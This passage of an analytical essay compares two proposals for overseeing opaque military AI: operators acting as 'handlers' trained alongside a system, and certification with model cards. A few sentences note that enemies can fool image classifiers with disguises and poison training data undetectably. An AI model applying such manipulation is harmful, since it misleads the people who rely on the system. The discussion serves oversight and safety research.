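These experiments support showing trainees a real failure of each function they will rely on, as Bahner and colleagues recommend. They give weaker support to teaching general rules for diagnosis, and almost none to the idea that doubt learned from one kind of failure will spread to others. Patriot's instructors could follow the advice about functions, because engineers can list what the system does, such as classifying tracks, identifying friends and launching missiles. An analyst's chatbot is harder to cover, because the analyst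 can ask it to do almost anything with a document, and each new request may be a separate function with its own failures.

The experimental conditions were also easier than those of an air battle. Trainees in the Swiss experiment took more than five minutes on average to identify a new fault, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute. The students in the spacecraft simulator could always click through to accurate readings that did not depend on the aid. The battery in Kuwait had no such readings, and on the *Gettysburg* the equipment that should have supplied them was failing. Failures were also frequent in the simulator. Students who kept checking often after an early failure had to do so for two hours and 20 correct diagnoses, while a Patriot crew may watch thousands of correctly classified tracks before the next false one.

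## The proposal to treat operators as handlers

Explanation tools and training have so far done little to help people work out why a learned system has failed in a new way. Some philosophers doubt that operators of the most opaque systems will ever be able to do this. They propose that operators instead learn how a system behaves by working with it for a long time, much as a dog handler gets to know a dog. Wood and Rebera trace the comparison to earlier work by Wood, who distinguished an operator who merely uses a system from one who is "richly teamed with" it. By July 2026 the idea had become a full proposal covering a system's whole life, from design to repair.

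### What a handler does

A handler helps prepare an opaque system for its work, decides whether conditions are right for using it, and is responsible for the result. The role is based on that of a soldier who handles a combat assault dog. The dog can act against orders for reasons the soldier cannot see, but the soldier knows it well enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Other writers have compared military AI to the centaur, half human and half horse. In the handler proposal, this comparison is rejected because it hides how far a system can act on its own, where a person cannot intervene.

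Under the proposal, much of the handler's work would come before deployment. An army that buys a finished system and then assigns operators to it is like someone who hands a trained dog to a stranger and expects it to obey. Handlers would instead be present while developers train the system, learning what data it is trained on, what mistakes it makes and how the developers correct them. They would also try to trick or break it to learn its limits first-hand. After a mission, they would help technicians trace faults and have some say in any retraining.

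The resulting trust would be narrower than trust in a person or a dog. Psychologists who study trust in robots divide it into beliefs that a robot is capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. Testing can support the first two beliefs, and a system that always holds back when a target is unclear might loosely count as ethical, but it is unclear how a machine could be sincere. Too much attachment is also dangerous. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. A possible remedy is to pair the handler with software that is loaded into a vehicle shortly before use, so that losing the vehicle does not mean losing the AI.

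Officers would order a task, and the handler would judge whether the system could carry it out lawfully in those conditions. A handler who thought the danger to civilians too great would have to stop the strike. The handler would also be responsible for what the system did, as a dog handler is for a dog let off the leash. This is meant to address the worry about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is accountable when an autonomous machine does harm.

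A duty to refuse would give operators more authority than the Patriot crews had in practice. Holding them responsible for every outcome is harder to defend, because many weapons can run the same model. One fault could appear on all of them at once, and a handler may have had no way to foresee it. The Army's board wanted to reprimand the Patriot tactical director for failing to abort within seconds. Handlers would often face that kind of blame unless investigators considered what the handlers could have known at the time.

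### Knowing when without knowing why

The proposal rests on the philosophical claim that using a system reliably may require a well-founded sense of when it performs well, but not an account of its reasons. People trust colleagues without seeing into their minds, and experienced pilots can feel that something is wrong with an aircraft before they can name the fault. In combat, such a feeling would also be quicker to act on than an explanation. Explanations could still help a handler who already knows the system, but they could also create false confidence and weaken the handler's doubts.

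The comparison with colleagues is weaker than it looks, because people have practised predicting one another all their lives and tend to find the same things difficult. Learned systems can fail on cases that people find easy. A handler can also see when a dog is frightened, but a classifier can display a wrong label with as much apparent confidence as a right one.

The proposal concedes that familiarity with a dog does not always make its owner better at predicting its behaviour, though owners can often tell when something is wrong with it. It also concedes that handlers would need some technical knowledge. It recommends that they regard the system as a collaborator, whether or not it is really an agent. This is risky, because some of the StarCraft players misread their AI by treating it as a person.

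The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on biased judgement, and Gary Klein, known for the model of expert decisions that Hawley's team used, came from opposing traditions but agreed on when intuition deserves trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Feeling sure is not a reliable sign of being right. They considered war uncertain but still regular enough for skilled intuition to be useful. A handler's gut feeling could therefore deserve considerable trust, provided that the handler has often learned whether earlier feelings were correct.

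### Judgement as a limited supply

Wood and Rebera also argue that, by default, commanders should not use opaque systems. They treat judgement as a finite resource that fatigue, stress and heavy decision-making use up. They think a commander should hand a task to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before making all the decisions that matter, and if neither her colleagues nor a more predictable system can take on enough of the load.

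In their example, a commander watches an enemy mobilise. She can cope for now, but not if the enemy opens a second front. She might let an opaque system analyse sensor data, or let it intercept missiles and drones while she makes every other decision herself. The less she knows about the system, the more tightly she should limit where, when and against what it operates. If a commander is not honest enough about her own limits to decide how to use the system, her superior should take that decision away from her.

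Wood and Rebera think such choices need experience and good character because no set of rules can list everything that matters. A recognition system might correctly identify an enemy soldier who is bathing, and the law might permit an attack, but a person could still see a reason to hold fire. They treat rules as a check on intuition, so a commander whose instinct departs sharply from the rules should reconsider.

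The weak point is that a tired commander has to judge how tired she is. Wood and Rebera imagine a meter running from 100 to 0 and suggest that someone who has delegated tasks correctly should finish the day close to 0. That would leave almost nothing in reserve for a surprise. Bainbridge argued that an operator who takes over from a failing machine needs a lighter workload than usual.

Their default also fits poorly with the handler proposal, because people get to know a system by using it. An army could reconcile the two by practising often with a system that it rarely uses in combat. Handlers would then develop their intuition mostly in exercises, and its value would depend on how closely the war resembled them.

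### One operator and one recognition aid

Suppose an operator spends six months with a learned aid that labels vehicles in drone video. All the practice takes place on a desert range, where instructors know what every vehicle is. The aid labels 2,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong. Of those errors, 70 fall among the 200 vehicles filmed in low sun, when the aid tends to label fuel trucks as missile launchers. It is therefore wrong 35 per cent of the time in low sun and less than 2 per cent of the time otherwise. (These figures are invented.)

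The operator learns to get a second view of any vehicle filmed in low sun and to accept the other labels, without finding out that long shadows cause the problem. The range meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions because the errors follow a pattern and the instructors reveal each one.

The unit moves to snowy, wooded country, and the aid's error rate in good light rises to 10 per cent. Among 1,800 vehicles filmed in good light, the operator now accepts 180 wrong labels instead of 30. On the range, the operator would have discovered the first of these errors after about ten labels. In the field, the operator may find out whether the label was right for only one vehicle in 20, so discovering the first error would take about 200 labels on average.

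The Maven targeting system had a similar problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, recounts in an April 2026 paper that the system's image recognition was trained on data from the American war in Afghanistan. It was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, and the model needed satellite images of Ukraine added to its training data. A handler who had watched Maven's training could have warned of this before the first mission. On new terrain, a handler's most valuable contribution would be knowing what the system's training data lacked, though this would not show which labels were wrong.

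In the desert example, the enemy now starts to disguise its vehicles. Researchers have used tape to make an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A handler who had spent weeks trying to fool the aid would at least know that such tricks work. But a clever enemy would use them at midday, when this handler has learned to accept the label. The predictable behavior that helps a handler supervise a system also helps an enemy manipulate it.

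An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the model misidentifies certain objects. A handler present during training might not notice, because the model could perform normally on everything else. ARI says the operator would have no means of detecting this in real time, but it also argues for keeping people involved because they can recognise attacks that algorithms miss. Both claims can be true, depending on what the operator sees. An operator can reject the label "launcher" if the video plainly shows a civilian car, but not if the display shows only a symbol on a map.

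However, that protection comes from having a clear view, and months of working with the aid add little to it. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which participants chose whether to shoot in simulated battles, with or without AI that analysed what they saw. In simple situations, where participants were confident of what they saw, the AI made no significant difference to their choices. Handlers would presumably matter more when the view is unclear, but they would then also have less evidence to check a gut feeling against.

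Now suppose the desert and the enemy stay the same, but developers release a retrained version of the aid. Even if accuracy rises, the operator may keep checking vehicles in low sun while the new version makes its mistakes at noon. The operator still knows how to look for weak spots and can run the list of 100 old failures through the new version. This will show whether the old errors remain, but finding new ones takes fresh tests with known answers.

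If it takes six months to get to know the aid and a new version arrives every three months, the operator never fully knows any version. Giving operators a say in retraining would help if it let a unit postpone an update during an operation, although the unit would then keep the old version's errors. Units would also lose knowledge when personnel rotate, because a departing handler can give a successor a list of failures but not a feel for the system.

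### Certification before purchase

ARI would put the main effort into design and procurement. It calls brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack "upstream design problems, not operator problems". Developers choose the training data and decide how to test a system before an operator first sees it, and the operator cannot undo those choices by being vigilant. ARI wants Congress to require developers to show that a system meets standards for robustness, human oversight, verification, explainability and privacy before they can win a contract.

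Each certified system would come with a model card, a standard document listing the gaps in its training data, the conditions in which testers had validated it, its known failures and the uses for which it was not certified. The operator in the example might read on the first day that the aid was certified only for desert, rather than discover the limit after 200 labels in the snow. A replacement operator would get the same information. The Patriot case strongly supports this idea, because its crews never learned what the pre-war tests had found.

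A card can list only the failures that testers have found, and it goes out of date when developers retrain the model. The explainability standard is also hard to apply to a system that is opaque in principle. Certifiers would have to either accept approximate explanations, despite the weaknesses that experiments have found in them, or reject many learned systems.

ARI also wants the law to guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. It bases the figure partly on research into how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp a traffic situation, and describes it as the lower end of what might work. Commanders could obtain waivers, and defensive systems that must respond without delay, which might well include Patriot and Aegis, would be exempt. ARI says that the operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than ten seconds, but according to the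 British inquiry the Patriot crew had about a minute, so a five-second guarantee would not have helped them.

The two proposals would cost a military different things.

| | Handlers | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Main effort | During the system's training and throughout its use | Before the contract |
| What the military must provide | Months of soldiers' time, stable assignments and access to developers | Independent testers, realistic test data and the will to reject a product |
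| In unfamiliar conditions | The handler decides whether to hold back | The card rules out uses that testers have not validated |
| After an update | The handler gets to know the system again | Testers repeat the relevant tests |
| Main weakness | A gut feeling may be wrong or out of date | Testers may miss a failure |

A military could adopt both. Wood and Rebera present good judgement as one layer of protection alongside technical and institutional ones, and ARI accepts that operators also need training and well-designed displays. A card would give a new handler a starting point, and handlers could report failures to include on the next card. The two sides disagree about how much to expect of the operator. ARI's argument is stronger for faults that exist before delivery, since a handler can at most work around them. But testers cannot test a system in every battlefield condition, and someone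 in the field has to notice when conditions no longer match the card.

Neither proposal is supported by a trial. The paper proposing handlers offers a philosophical argument, which it calls a sketch, and leaves to future research whether handlers would do better with explanations or without them. ARI draws on past accidents and technical research but offers no measurements of crews using certified systems. The closest evidence for handling comes from the students who learned from seeing a diagnostic aid fail. The West Point cadets relied on an uninformative "tested" label, which suggests that crews may also rely on certification when it is uninformative.

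In a fair test, one group of soldiers would spend several months with a recognition aid while its developers trained it, and another group would get a model card and an ordinary course. Researchers would then change the terrain, the enemy's disguises and the software, one at a time, and count the wrong labels each group caught and the correct labels it rejected.
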